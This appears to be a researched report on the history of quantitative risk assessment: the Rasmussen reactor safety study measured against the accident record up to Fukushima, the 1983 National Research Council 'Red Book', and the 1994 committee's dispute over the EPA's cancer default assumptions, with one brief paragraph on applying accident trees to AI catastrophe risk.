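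They also reported evidence on whether the rods can all fail. A test at an American-designed boiling water reactor in Germany showed that the rapid shutdown system did not work. The NRC's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 1.5 in 1,000 per year. If monthly tests leave a fault undiscovered for two weeks on average, the system will be out of order about 6 of every 100,000 times the reactor needs it. That is four to five times Rasmussen's estimate. A single event is poor evidence about frequency, but it makes the word "incredible" hard to defend. Weinberg had treated the question as one that science could never answer, but six years later engineers had some data on it.

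### Three Mile Island and later experience

The review group could not agree on whether Rasmussen's team had found all the important accident sequences. Some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that the team had missed one. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already proved.

The group reported in September 1978. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, light-water reactors, the type Rasmussen had studied, had run for about 700 reactor-years. At the rate he had estimated, the expected number of core melts in that time was 0.035, so the chance of at least one was about 3 percent. In the mid-1980s, Weinberg noted in *Science and Its Limits* that the damaged reactor differed from the two in the study, and that this could explain most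 of the discrepancy. The explanation may well be right, but it confirms the reviewers' complaint that two reactors were a poor basis for predicting the behaviour of 100.

The study's defenders set a tight limit on how far it could have underestimated the probability of a core melt. *WASH-1400*, a 1981 article in *Nuclear Technology* named after the study's document number, concluded that Rasmussen's median estimate could be too low by a factor of 4 at most. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed on that limit and considered the mean estimate most likely 12 times too high, although it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. Experience alone could not have supported so tight a limit. By the 3/N rule, ruling out a rate four times Rasmussen's takes 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had counted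 about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors and some 2,000 for naval ones, whose relevance they questioned. The 1981 article relied partly on an expected increase in experience.

Weinberg was more cautious. Light-water reactors had run for another 1,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a core melt, but he calculated that there was only a 22 percent chance of this if the true rate was one in 1,000 per reactor-year. By then, Rasmussen acknowledged that his own estimate might be wrong by a factor of 10. Weinberg expected further experience to settle the question, because if 500 reactors ran until 2000 without another core melt, the rate would almost certainly be below one in 3,000.

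Light-water reactors did reach 2000 without another core melt, but three melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 after an earthquake and tsunami. (The Chernobyl reactor, destroyed in 1986, had a different design.) The table compares this record with Rasmussen's rate of one in 20,000. The calculations were made for this report, and the last two rows use a round figure of 10,000 reactor-years for light-water reactors worldwide.

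| Period | Reactor-years | Core melts expected | Core melts observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Three Mile Island | 700 | 0.035 | 1 | 3% |
| To the mid-1980s | 2,200 | 0.11 | 1 | 10% |
| To Fukushima, counting it as one accident | 10,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 9% |
| To Fukushima, counting each reactor | 10,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2% |

The last two rows differ so much because the chance calculation assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three, the record suggests a rate four to eight times Rasmussen's. That rate is near or beyond the edge of his original error bounds but within his later ones. The comparison is rough because his team studied American plants and the record covers the whole world.

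After Fukushima, critics drew on the same record to object that calculated probabilities were much lower than simple accident statistics. They also objected that no assessment had predicted what happened there (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*). George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, considered the first objection oversimplified and thought the second came from misunderstanding what such models are for. The table partly supports him on the first point, since the size of the gap depends heavily on how one counts. But the critics are right that the original estimate was probably too low. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) goes further and calls reactor safety assessments fundamentally implausible.

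All this evidence concerns core melts, so it is of little help in checking the figure of one in ten million for an accident with 100 or more early deaths. That probability also depends on whether the containment holds, which way the wind blows and how many people live nearby. Further experience will not settle the number of later deaths either. For the worst accident they considered, Rasmussen's team predicted 3,300 early deaths and 1,500 cancers a year among 10 million exposed people. Weinberg pointed out that almost all of those cancers came from doses below 1,000 millirems a year, where the dose-response curve is disputed. He suggested that future assessments give the total radiation dose to people exposed at those levels and leave out the number of cancers.

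### Finding weak points

The method is easier to defend as a way to rank failures than as a way to estimate total risk. An engineer can use an accident tree to find which failures matter most in a particular reactor, and the ranking may be right even if the probabilities are wrong, as long as the errors affect every path about equally. Rasmussen's team found that a check valve contributed more than anything else to the probability of a core melt in the pressurised water reactor they studied. By 1978, the reactors with this problem had received attention. Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC use such findings to direct its research and inspections, even where the data were too poor for a reliable total.

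The team had also identified small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require a shutdown) as important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC had not adjusted its priorities to match. At Three Mile Island six months later, a relief valve stuck open after a transient, coolant escaped, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The team had therefore ranked the right kind of accident as important, although its overall probability estimate had made any core melt look remote. A ranking leaves out accidents that nobody thought of, and a government cannot use it to decide whether to build reactors at all. The NRC formally adopted a policy of promoting the method in 1995, but it does not base decisions on the results alone.

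If someone used an accident tree to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, most of the inputs would be personal judgments, because the steps by which an AI system might cause one have no failure record comparable to those Rasmussen's team could look up for pumps and valves. Copies of one AI model that check each other's work are also likely to share the same faults, so treating them as independent would repeat the mistake of multiplying the failure rates of control rods. A few years without a catastrophe would not prove much either, because the 3/N rule assumes that the systems stay roughly the same, and developers replace their models within months. An accident tree could still show a developer which safeguards would cause the most trouble if they failed.

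## The 1983 federal report on risk assessment

Rasmussen's team calculated the risk of reactor accidents and left others to decide whether that risk was acceptable. Agencies that regulated carcinogens usually did both jobs. By the early 1980s, their critics suspected officials of deciding what to do about a chemical and then adjusting the estimate of risk to match. Congress asked for a study of whether a separate body should estimate the risks. A committee of the National Research Council published the study, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book, in March 1983. The committee wanted agencies to distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, but it opposed giving the two tasks to different organisations, and it argued that some policy choices would always remain inside risk assessment. People often summarise the report as a proposal to separate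 the science of risk from the politics of regulation, which leaves out both of these qualifications.

### The request from Congress

Congress ordered the study in a 1980 law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paid for it. Frank Press, the National Research Council's chairman, wrote in a covering letter that agencies often struggled to present a convincing scientific basis for their decisions, and listed saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation, asbestos and air pollutants among the recent disputes. Congress wanted to know whether agencies should separate the analysis of risks from decisions about policy, whether a single organisation could assess risks for all of them, and whether they could follow the same guidelines. The committee did not have to resolve scientific disputes about carcinogens or say how much risk society should accept.

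The committee had 14 members and worked from October 1981 to January 1983. Reuel Stallones, of the University of Texas School of Public Health, chaired it. The members included a law professor, a political scientist and a researcher from the National Cancer Institute, as well as employees of the chemical company American Cyanamid and the United Auto Workers union. The committee concentrated on four agencies: the EPA, the FDA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

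The most serious complaint against these agencies was bias. According to critics, officials who expected to defend a decision in court overstated the risks they had decided to regulate and understated those they had decided to leave alone. Critics partly blamed the agencies' lawyers, who helped write the documents and wanted every available argument in them. Critics also complained that agencies could not attract enough good scientists, that two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same chemical, and that companies had to argue the same science several times. The public tended to judge the size of a risk by what the government did about it, which could be badly misleading because some laws required an agency to ban a substance however small the risk.

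Three proposals had prompted the study. They came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a House bill, H.R. 638, and the American Industrial Health Council. The council, whose representatives before the committee included employees of Procter and Gamble and Monsanto, wanted a science panel. Reformers more generally had suggested giving risk assessment to a single body outside the government, or to a single government unit serving every agency. A milder suggestion was to create separate assessment units within the agencies and have independent scientists review their work.

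These proposals drew partly on the "science court" that Arthur Kantrowitz had put forward in the 1970s. Scientists on opposite sides of a dispute would testify and cross-examine each other before a panel of judges, who would be scientists from relevant fields who were not involved in the dispute. Using scientists as judges addressed Weinberg's objection that lawyers cannot tell which expert is more competent. But the court also depended on separating the scientific parts of a public decision from the political parts, and the committee came to doubt that anyone could do this completely.

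### The four steps

People used "risk assessment" in several senses at the time, sometimes only for numerical estimates and sometimes for economic analysis as well. The committee defined it to include descriptions in words as well as numbers, and left economic analysis to risk management. The committee also divided risk assessment into four steps.

In hazard identification, assessors judge whether a substance can cause a particular harm. The evidence may come from studies of people, animal tests, quick laboratory tests on cells or bacteria, or a chemical's resemblance to known carcinogens. The committee considered the quick tests useful for screening chemicals and supporting other evidence, but rarely if ever sufficient on their own. An assessment can end at this step if assessors find no hazard or if the law requires a ban on any carcinogen.

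Dose-response assessment estimates how the probability of harm changes with the dose. The assessor has to extrapolate from high doses to low ones and from animals to people, and also allow for differences among people. For example, a study of factory workers may underestimate the danger to children.

Exposure assessment estimates how many people come into contact with the substance, how much of it they take in and for how long. The same solvent may be fairly harmless outdoors and dangerous in a small, badly ventilated room. Exposures also interact. People who both smoke and work with asbestos develop far more cancer than one would expect from the separate effects, but assessors usually have no data on such combinations.

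Risk characterisation combines the results into an estimate of the total harm and describes the uncertainties. In the invented example of the rats, the linear model predicted 20 extra cancers per million people. If the exposure assessment shows that 3 million people receive that dose, the estimate is 60 extra cancers under the linear model and none under the threshold model.

The committee acknowledged that risk management, which follows risk assessment, requires value judgments about how much risk is acceptable and what costs are reasonable. It also expected assessors and managers to pass work back and forth. An official choosing between a filter and a ban needs to know what risk would remain under each, so the assessor has to recalculate exposure for both.

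### Fifty points of judgment

The committee also listed the points in a carcinogen assessment where the evidence runs out and the assessor has to use judgment, which most summaries of the Red Book leave out. It listed 50 points, with 25 in hazard identification, 13 in dose-response assessment, 8 in exposure assessment and 4 in risk characterisation, and warned that the list was not complete.

| Step | Judgment points listed | One of the questions |
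|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 25 | Is one positive animal study enough, or must a second confirm it? |
| Dose-response assessment | 13 | Should the assessor use the best estimate of risk or an upper confidence limit? |
| Exposure assessment | 8 | How should one estimate the exposure of pregnant women and young children? |
| Risk characterisation | 4 | Which groups of people should be the main targets for protection? |

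At many of these points, the assessor can choose among several scientifically plausible ways to bridge the gap, which the committee called inference options. An assessor with two options at each of 10 points could make 1,024 different combinations of choices from the same data. Some gaps exist because nobody has studied the chemical well enough. Others come from the limits of scientific theory, and further tests on the chemical would not close them.

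The questions also differ in how much science can contribute to the answer. Most scientists accept that animal tests are relevant to people, so an assessor has fairly strong scientific support for relying on them. It is harder to settle how statistically significant a result must be, because a stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. The committee listed that question three times under hazard identification, for human studies, animal tests and quick laboratory tests. Which groups to protect is clearly a question of values, yet the committee placed it within risk assessment.

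The committee concluded that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine," some of the choices among inference options. It added that leaving a choice to a scientist does not remove policy considerations from it. Suppose a chemical causes many more tumours in one strain of mouse than in any other animal, and an assessor must decide whether to base the risk estimate on that strain. The assessor may consider the type of tumour, the sex of the animals and the conditions of the experiment, and decide using a mixture of fact, experience and personal values that is hard to disentangle. The assessor will probably regard the result as a scientific judgment, while a regulatory official may see it as a decision about how cautious the government should be.

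The EPA had recently had a dispute of this kind. In 1980, it set up a subcommittee of outside experts to review its assessments of six airborne chemicals, including trichloroethylene and toluene. Members questioned whether an increase in liver tumours in mice was enough to call a chemical a carcinogen, and whether the EPA should rely on a single model to extrapolate to low doses. They treated these as mainly scientific questions. The EPA's staff replied in effect that science could inform the answers but not supply them, and that the agency had already settled the matter by choosing the conservative options in its guidelines. The subcommittee never wrote a report, so it was unclear exactly what it had criticised. The two sides had still not fully resolved their differences when the Red Book went to press.

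### Risk assessment policy

The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the policy that guides risk management. Risk assessment policy includes deciding how cautious to be when the science does not favour one option. Risk management policy includes considering what a restriction would cost and whether voters would tolerate it. The committee thought at least some of the controversy over regulation arose because people had confused the two.

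Officials' wishes can influence an assessment in two ways. An agency may be equally cautious about every chemical because its leaders generally favour protection, or it may use cautious assumptions for the chemicals it wants to restrict and lenient ones for those it wants to leave alone. The committee mainly wanted to prevent the second. It warned that letting something like a chemical's economic importance influence the estimate of risk would seriously undermine the integrity of the assessment. The agency would lose its credibility even if the estimate only appeared to be influenced in this way.

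Deciding how cautious an agency should be about chemicals in general also means judging what protection is worth, and officials could reasonably claim that judgment as part of their job. The committee did not fully resolve this difficulty. It proposed that agencies make such choices once, in advance, and then apply them to a whole series of chemicals. Value judgments still affect the assessment, but agencies make them before anyone knows which company will lose money or which community is at risk. In practice, the committee's distinction depends at least as much on when agencies make a choice and how generally it applies as on whether the choice is scientific.

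### What the choice of model can decide

The 90-fold disagreement among models of the carcinogen dimethylnitrosamine shows why these choices matter. Suppose that officials have already accepted a risk of one in a million, people's diet contains 1 part per billion of the chemical, and people and rats run the same risk at the same concentration.

Under the one-hit model, the risk reaches one in a million at 0.03 parts per billion and is almost exactly proportional to dose at these levels. The risk from the diet is therefore 1/0.03, or about 33 in a million, and the officials have to act. Under the multihit model, the risk reaches one in a million only at 2.7 parts per billion, so the diet is within the limit and they do not have to act. The officials accept the same level of risk in both cases, so the assessor's choice of model determines whether they have to act.

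The choice of method for converting doses from rats to people can also reverse the outcome, because it can change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35. If the assessor had reached 33 in a million using the method that gives the highest risk, the method that gives the lowest would reduce it to just under one in a million, and the diet would again be acceptable. An official who sees only the final number cannot tell that either choice could have reversed the outcome.

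### What the committee recommended

The committee first recommended that agencies maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them. It counted the policy judgments within an assessment as part of risk assessment, along with the scientific findings, and assigned political, economic and technical considerations to risk management. To make the distinction visible, agencies would write down each assessment and explain why they chose one inference option over another. Independent scientists would review the major assessments. An official reading an assessment of dimethylnitrosamine would then at least learn that the assessor had used the one-hit model, and why.

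The committee also wanted all federal agencies to follow uniform inference guidelines, which state in advance which option an assessor should use, such as a particular model for low doses. Without a guideline, an assessor may make the same choice for chemical after chemical, but outsiders cannot know this or be sure that the next assessment will do the same. The four agencies had cooperated on guidelines for carcinogens in 1979, but the group that wrote them disbanded in 1981. The committee found no difference in the agencies' laws that should prevent them from trying again. Although one law might require a ban and another a weighing of costs, agencies can calculate risk in the same way and use the estimate differently.

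Guidelines make it harder to tailor an assessment to a decision, but they can also lead assessors to ignore good evidence about an unusual chemical. The committee therefore wanted guidelines flexible enough to allow for such evidence. It also recognised that assessments serve different purposes. Worst-case assumptions may be sensible when an agency is deciding which chemicals to test first, because research should go to the most important gaps in knowledge, but they may be inappropriate when it is about to impose costly controls. If a product's survival is at stake and the company may sue, the agency may need a far more detailed scientific argument.

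Finally, the committee asked Congress to establish an independent Board on Risk Assessment Methods. The board would draft the guidelines and revise them as science advanced, study how well they worked, identify the research that assessors needed, and explain the policy consequences of each inference option. It would address general questions away from the pressure of particular cases, while the agencies continued to assess individual chemicals. Press was unenthusiastic about this idea. The committee proposed to place the board under the National Academy of Sciences, and he wrote that the Academy would consider any such request afresh.

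A board of scientists could explain what each option implied, but its scientific expertise would not entitle it to decide how cautious the country should be. The committee partly allowed for this by having the board recommend guidelines and leaving the agencies to decide whether to adopt them. But if the agencies accepted whatever the board proposed, scientists would be setting risk assessment policy for the whole government.

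### Why it rejected a separate organisation

The committee's main argument against moving risk assessment out of the agencies was that this would not produce new knowledge. It considered the shortage of data the basic problem, and a new organisation would face the same gaps. Better assessments would not end the political conflict either, because manufacturers would still object to restrictions and exposed people to delay.

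The report also predicted that a separate organisation would do some harm. Assessors and officials need to talk to each other, for example when an official wants to know what effect a proposed filter would have. An outside body would respond more slowly to an agency's deadlines and priorities, and setting it up would disrupt existing work for uncertain benefits.

The argument about data only partly answers the critics, who had complained about bias as well as ignorance. Poor data make bias easier, because an official who wants a particular answer can choose among more plausible assumptions. The committee relied on guidelines, written explanations and outside review to limit this freedom. These may be enough to expose a selective choice if the reviewers are independent and the agency has to consider their comments.

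The government already had some experience with separation. When Congress created OSHA's system of workplace regulation in 1970, it placed the health experts in another department so that they would be less exposed to political influence. The committee compared such arrangements with agencies that employed their own assessors and found no clear advantage in either. But the agencies also differed in their laws, staff and history, so the comparison could not have revealed a modest benefit from separation. The committee admitted that predicting the effects of a reorganisation was "unavoidably judgmental".

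The report's evidence on outside review was more specific. Since the 1970s, a seven-member Scientific Advisory Panel had reviewed the EPA's decisions on pesticides. The EPA's administrator chose the members from nominees of two federal science agencies, and the panel met in public. Some critics of the EPA had expected the panel to reject the agency's science, but over five years it agreed with most of the assessments it reviewed. The committee thought the panel had probably improved the EPA's analyses and made them more credible to both industry and environmental groups.

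However, the panel also dealt with policy. Members of the public raised regulatory questions at its meetings, and Congress had required it to review proposed actions that combined an assessment with a policy choice. The panel declined to support the EPA's plan for a wide-ranging hearing on the herbicide 2,4,5-T because it thought the agency needed more data first. The EPA had not asked for the panel's approval and held the hearing anyway. The panel's record supports the committee's view that independent scientists can be useful without taking over the assessments. It also suggests that a fully separate organisation would have had trouble staying out of policy.

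### Adoption by the EPA, Codex and the European Union

William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, returned to lead the agency in 1983 after a scandal had forced out much of its leadership. He adopted the Red Book's terms almost at once, and told the National Academy of Sciences that June that risk assessment and risk management should be kept as separate as possible. This went somewhat beyond the committee's conceptual distinction, but it suited the EPA, which needed to convince people that politics no longer dictated its science. Ruckelshaus knew the data could be manipulated, and in a 1984 lecture he compared risk assessment data to a captured spy, who will tell you anything you want to hear if you torture him long enough.

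After the Red Book, the EPA published a framework in 1984 and guidelines in 1986, and built a database of the health effects of individual substances. In the 1990s, it adapted the four steps to ecological risks, such as harm to wildlife. In a history of its own practice, the EPA calls the Red Book groundbreaking and credits it with principles that the agency still used decades later.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards for two United Nations agencies. Its 2003 working principles use nearly the same four steps as the American report and call for a "functional separation" between risk assessment and risk management, while treating interaction between the two as essential. They also include risk assessment policy, which they describe as guidelines for choosing among options and for the value judgments involved. Risk managers are supposed to set this policy before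 an assessment begins, in consultation with the assessors and other interested parties. This makes officials responsible for how cautious the assessors will be, settling a question that the American committee had left partly open.

The European Union went further and created the kind of organisation that the committee had rejected. During the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (mad cow disease), many Europeans lost confidence in official assurances about beef. In Britain, the same ministry had been responsible for food safety and for promoting farming. A 2002 EU law established the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks, and left decisions about what to allow to the European Commission, the member states and the European Parliament.

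The Commission sends EFSA questions and agrees deadlines with it, which reduces the danger of the slow and irrelevant assessments that had worried the Americans. But the assessments still contain policy, even though a separate body makes them. EFSA's scientists have recommended default values for use when data are missing, including the traditional safety factor of 100 for extrapolating from animals to people. Such a factor depends partly on biology and partly on a judgment about how much protection is enough, so it is risk assessment policy in the Red Book's sense even when independent scientists choose it.

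### Jasanoff's criticism and a committee member's defence

In *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, examined disputes over carcinogens and argued that scientists, officials and interest groups all define the boundary between science and policy in ways that serve their own interests. Whether the label "science" or "policy" prevails determines whether scientists or officials have the right to answer a question. She applied this argument to both Weinberg's idea of trans-science and the distinction between risk assessment and risk management.

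The dispute over the six airborne chemicals fits her account well. The outside experts called the meaning of mouse liver tumours a scientific question, which would have given them the authority to settle it, while the EPA's staff called it a policy question, which left the decision with the agency. Industry's support for a science panel looks similar, because a panel would have taken power from regulators whom industry considered hostile. The committee's own terms also classed risk assessment policy as part of assessment, which gave assessors a claim to choices that were partly about values.

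Jasanoff's argument is a good reason to ask who benefits from a proposed boundary, but it does not show that every boundary is arbitrary. A company may have selfish reasons for saying that an agency treated its product differently from others, and still be right. The committee's rule against selective caution is also easier to check than a general claim to have separated science from values. If an agency counts benign tumours against one chemical and ignores them for another, anyone who reads both assessments can see the difference and ask for a scientific reason.

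In the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), D. Warner North, a member of the 1983 committee, said that it had advocated a conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, never a separation, and that assessors and managers had arguably been kept too far apart in practice. He described the committee's outline of the two as perhaps the most widely reproduced part of its report, but said that its main aim had been to improve how agencies summarise science for contentious decisions, rather than to recommend the four steps. By his account, the committee wanted agencies to do this through public written assessments, outside review and consistent guidelines.

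North's account agrees with the Red Book, which explicitly warned against isolating the two activities from each other. But the misreading was easy to make, because an agency can show that it has put assessors and managers in separate offices much more easily than it can show that it has explained the judgments in an assessment. North was also disappointed by how agencies had used their guidelines. The committee had expected detailed scientific arguments to replace simple assumptions when a major decision was at stake. According to North, agencies often used the simple assumptions for major decisions too, and rarely departed from them even though their guidelines allowed it.

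## Default assumptions about cancer, and the 1994 committee that split over them

The simple assumptions that North complained about were mainly the EPA's defaults for carcinogens, which the agency had published in its 1986 guidelines. In 1994, a second National Research Council committee, which again included North, reviewed how the EPA used them for air pollutants. The committee agreed that the EPA needed defaults but did not agree on a principle for choosing or abandoning them. Its report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), describes a default as allocating the burden of proof, because anyone who believes that a particular chemical has a threshold must persuade the agency.

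### Evidence and caution in four cancer defaults

The EPA treated tumours in animals as sufficient proof that a chemical could cause cancer in people. The evidence for this default is fairly strong, but it is cautious to treat an animal test as conclusive when nobody has adequate data on people. In 1991, the EPA made an exception for unleaded gasoline and several other substances that cause kidney tumours in male rats but not in females or other species. Researchers had traced the tumours to a protein that male rats produce and nobody had detected in people, so the agency decided to disregard them. Some scientists thought the protein might merely carry the chemicals to the kidney. If so, other proteins might do the same in people, and the tumours would be relevant to human risk.

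The EPA also assumed that people are at least as sensitive as the most sensitive group of animals tested. This is mostly a precaution, since assessors rarely know which strain or sex of rodent people resemble most. The agency based its estimate for the solvent trichloroethylene on liver tumours in a strain of mice that is particularly prone to them. For cadmium, it used data on exposed people instead. The best animal test would have given an estimate 50 times higher, although some of that gap may be because the body absorbs some cadmium compounds more easily than others.

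The EPA assumed that cancer risk at low doses is proportional to dose. *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, the second part of the 1994 report, separates the scientific support for this default from the policy judgment behind it. The committee concluded that the linear model had substantial support in data and theory, and that no alternative had enough support to replace it for most carcinogens. It also concluded that the linear model gives higher risks than most plausible alternatives. To justify using the model, the EPA also needed a policy judgment that it should choose a conservative model when it is uncertain which one is right. It had applied the linear default to all 38 air pollutants for which it had estimated the cancer risk from inhalation, even those, such as chloroform, that do not seem to damage genes directly.

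Finally, the EPA reported an upper confidence limit on the risk instead of the best estimate. In a typical animal test, chance variation in the number of tumours can leave a chemical's potency uncertain by a factor of 100,000, even if everyone accepts the same model. Statisticians can calculate the whole range, but reporting only its upper end is a decision to be cautious.

### The arithmetic of the linear default

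The simplest linear model treats cancer as the result of one random event, or "hit", in a cell. Suppose that a daily dose d causes qd hits on average, where q measures the chemical's potency. If hits happen independently, the chance of none is exp(−qd), so the added probability of cancer is

P(d) = 1 − exp(−qd)

This is the one-hit model. When qd is small, exp(−qd) is almost exactly 1 − qd, so P(d) ≈ qd, the straight line of the linear no-threshold model.

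The EPA's standard method, the linearized multistage procedure, allows for cancers that develop in several steps:

P(d) = 1 − exp[−(q₁d + q₂d² + …)]

As the dose falls, the terms with higher powers of d shrink much faster than q₁d. If the animal data curve sharply upwards, the best estimate of q₁ may be zero, and the predicted risk at low doses almost vanishes. The EPA therefore used the 95 percent upper confidence limit on q₁, which is always greater than zero, so its estimates were linear at low doses no matter how the animal data curved.

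An invented example shows how much stricter the default can be for a manufacturer. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in an extra 10 percent of rats at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, but no extra tumours at 1 milligram, and that people and rats run the same risk at the same dose per kilogram. A straight line from the 10 percent result down to zero gives a risk of 1 percent per milligram, so the dose with a one-in-a-million risk is 0.0001 milligrams (0.000095 by the exact one-hit formula). An assessor who believes in a threshold would instead divide the dose with no effect, 1 milligram, by a safety factor of 100 to get 0.01 milligrams, a hundred times more.

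Two scientists at the Food and Drug Administration proposed the safety factor in the early 1950s. They cited data suggesting that the average person might be up to 10 times as sensitive as a laboratory animal, and that some people might be up to 10 times as sensitive as the average person. They claimed only a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for the resulting dose and did not try to calculate a probability.

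| Assumption | Permitted dose (mg/kg/day) | Extra cancers per million at that dose, if the straight line is right |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, best estimate | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Straight line, 95% upper limit (5 tumours in 50 rats) | 0.000045 | 0.45 |
| Threshold, with a safety factor of 100 | 0.01 | 100 |

In this example, the upper confidence limit roughly halves the permitted dose, while the choice between a straight line and a threshold changes it a hundredfold. Finding no tumours at 1 milligram does not help the assessor choose. The straight line predicts a risk of 1 percent at that dose, or an average of half a tumour among 50 rats, so there is a 60 percent chance of seeing none even without a threshold.

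The EPA's standard for air pollutants was loose enough to allow either answer. The agency presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person, and aimed to bring as many people as possible below one in a million. If the straight-line assumption is right, the dose set by the threshold method carries a risk of one in 10,000, at the limit of what the EPA would accept.

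### Where the 1994 committee agreed and where it split

The committee agreed with the EPA's use of defaults, for the reasons the Red Book had given. But it found that the EPA had never explained the policy behind its choices or how much evidence it would need to depart from them. In practice, the agency seemed to depart from a default when its Science Advisory Board and other experts agreed that the evidence justified it. They agreed in the case of the male rats' kidney tumours, and the EPA departed from its default. When companies and scientists argued that trichloroethylene caused liver tumours in mice by a mechanism that might matter much less in people, the board called the theory "plausible but unproven" and the EPA kept the default.

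The EPA needed a principle for judging such cases consistently, but the committee could not agree on one. Some members favoured "plausible conservatism", which means choosing scientifically supported models that are unlikely to seriously underestimate the risk. Others wanted the agency to calculate the most likely value of the risk. The members did conclude that the choice "ultimately depends on policy judgments", because it concerns how to respond to uncertainty and which values to put first.

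They then disagreed about whether a scientific committee should recommend a principle. Many members wanted to leave the choice to people whom the public had chosen, directly or indirectly. They feared that a recommendation from scientists would make a value judgment look like a scientific finding, and they pointed out that Congress had set up a separate commission for policy questions. Other members replied that scientific experts should give their views on one of the most important choices in risk assessment. They thought it was no more a matter of policy than many other questions the committee had answered, and said that declining to recommend anything was itself a policy choice.

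The committee made no recommendation and printed two opposing papers by three of its members as appendices. Its silence favoured the conservative defaults the EPA already used, since the agency did not have to change them. But a recommendation would have carried scientific authority on a question that the committee itself said science could not settle.

### Finkel's case for plausible conservatism

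In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, the risk analyst Adam Finkel argued that an official who has to act under uncertainty will sometimes overestimate a risk and sometimes underestimate it, and must decide which mistake is worse. By conservatism he meant only that when the size of a risk is uncertain, society would rather waste some money than lose some lives. This is compatible with spending either a dollar or a billion dollars to save a life.

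An industry group had compared the EPA's estimates to an exaggerated forecast of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport. Finkel accepted the comparison but used it to argue for caution. Missing a plane is worse than waiting for one, so a sensible traveller who hears that the ticket queue may take either no time or 20 minutes will allow for the queue.

He also argued mathematically that an assessor who reports the median as the "best estimate" usually understates the risk, even for an official with no preference for caution. Such an official cares equally about both kinds of mistake and so wants the average of the possible risks, weighted by probability. A risk cannot be less than zero but can be many times larger than expected, so the average usually lies above the median. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve), the average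 is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. For an uncertainty of a factor of 10 in either direction, σ is 2.3 and the average is 14 times the median.

Finkel wanted the EPA to ask scientists which models are plausible and adopt as its default the one that tends to give the highest risk. Requiring plausibility limits how cautious an agency can be. For example, he excluded curves on which low doses are even more dangerous than the linear model predicts, because scientists did not consider them plausible as a general rule. The EPA would give up a default when a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists held that an alternative represented "the conservative end of the spectrum of plausible assumptions". A model that predicts lower risks could therefore replace the default only after scientists regarded the default as implausible. Finkel thought the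 case of the male rats' kidney tumours would probably pass this test.

He gave a practical reason for starting high. In his view, researchers had put far more money and attention into theories that would lower risk estimates, such as thresholds, than into theories that would raise them, such as harmful interactions between chemicals. The kidney tumours fit this pattern, because scientists studied them extensively when gasoline and several of the other chemicals involved were economically important. If the EPA starts with a high estimate, companies have a reason to pay for research that might correct it, whereas the people at risk can seldom afford the research that would show a low estimate to be too low.

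Finkel also doubted that using more data always makes an estimate more scientific. Suppose an assessor has results for four groups of rodents and pools them instead of using the most sensitive group. If people resemble the most sensitive group, pooling underestimates the risk to them. Until we know which group people resemble, the decision to pool depends on whether the assessor would rather overestimate or underestimate the risk.

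A better model can also unintentionally change how cautious an estimate is. The EPA had cut its risk estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by almost nine-tenths after researchers modelled how the bodies of mice and people break it down. But the agency had not considered the uncertainty in the new model's numbers. One later analysis suggested that, to account for this uncertainty and remain conservative, the EPA should have raised its original estimate instead.

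### The case for fuller use of science

Roger McClellan, a toxicologist, and North replied in *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They argued that making conservatism part of the test for replacing a default sets too high a standard for new evidence, though they did not object to conservative defaults themselves. Plausibility is very hard to disprove at doses where nobody can observe the effects, so a conservative default might remain in place almost indefinitely. Researchers would then see little point in doing the work that could replace it.

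Their other main objection was to reducing an assessment to a single number. If officials receive only one figure, based on conservative assumptions, whoever picks the assumptions effectively makes the regulation. McClellan and North wanted assessors to describe the plausible models and how likely each is, and to let officials decide how cautious to be. An official could override a conservative default but would have to call this policy and take responsibility for it. By analogy, they thought most travellers would rather hear that a drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20 percent chance of a 10-to-30-minute delay, than receive one cautious figure.

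McClellan and North also thought that a scientific committee should not choose defaults for the government, because scientists are no better qualified than other citizens to make the value judgments involved. Finkel thought they contradicted themselves by wanting scientists to weigh the plausibility of competing models but not to influence policy through the choice of defaults. He argued that an assessor must either present every conceivable interpretation of every study or leave some out, and that leaving some out takes judgment.

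Both appendices oppose reporting only the average of two conflicting risk estimates. Suppose that people receive 0.001 milligrams of the invented chemical per kilogram of body weight each day, and that scientists think there is a 90 percent chance that it has a threshold. The risk is either zero or 10 in a million, and the weighted average is one in a million. An official who saw only the average might dismiss the risk as trivial, although nobody believes one in a million is the true figure. Finkel would have kept the estimate of 10 in a million until scientists agreed to abandon the linear model. McClellan and North would have reported both possibilities with their probabilities.

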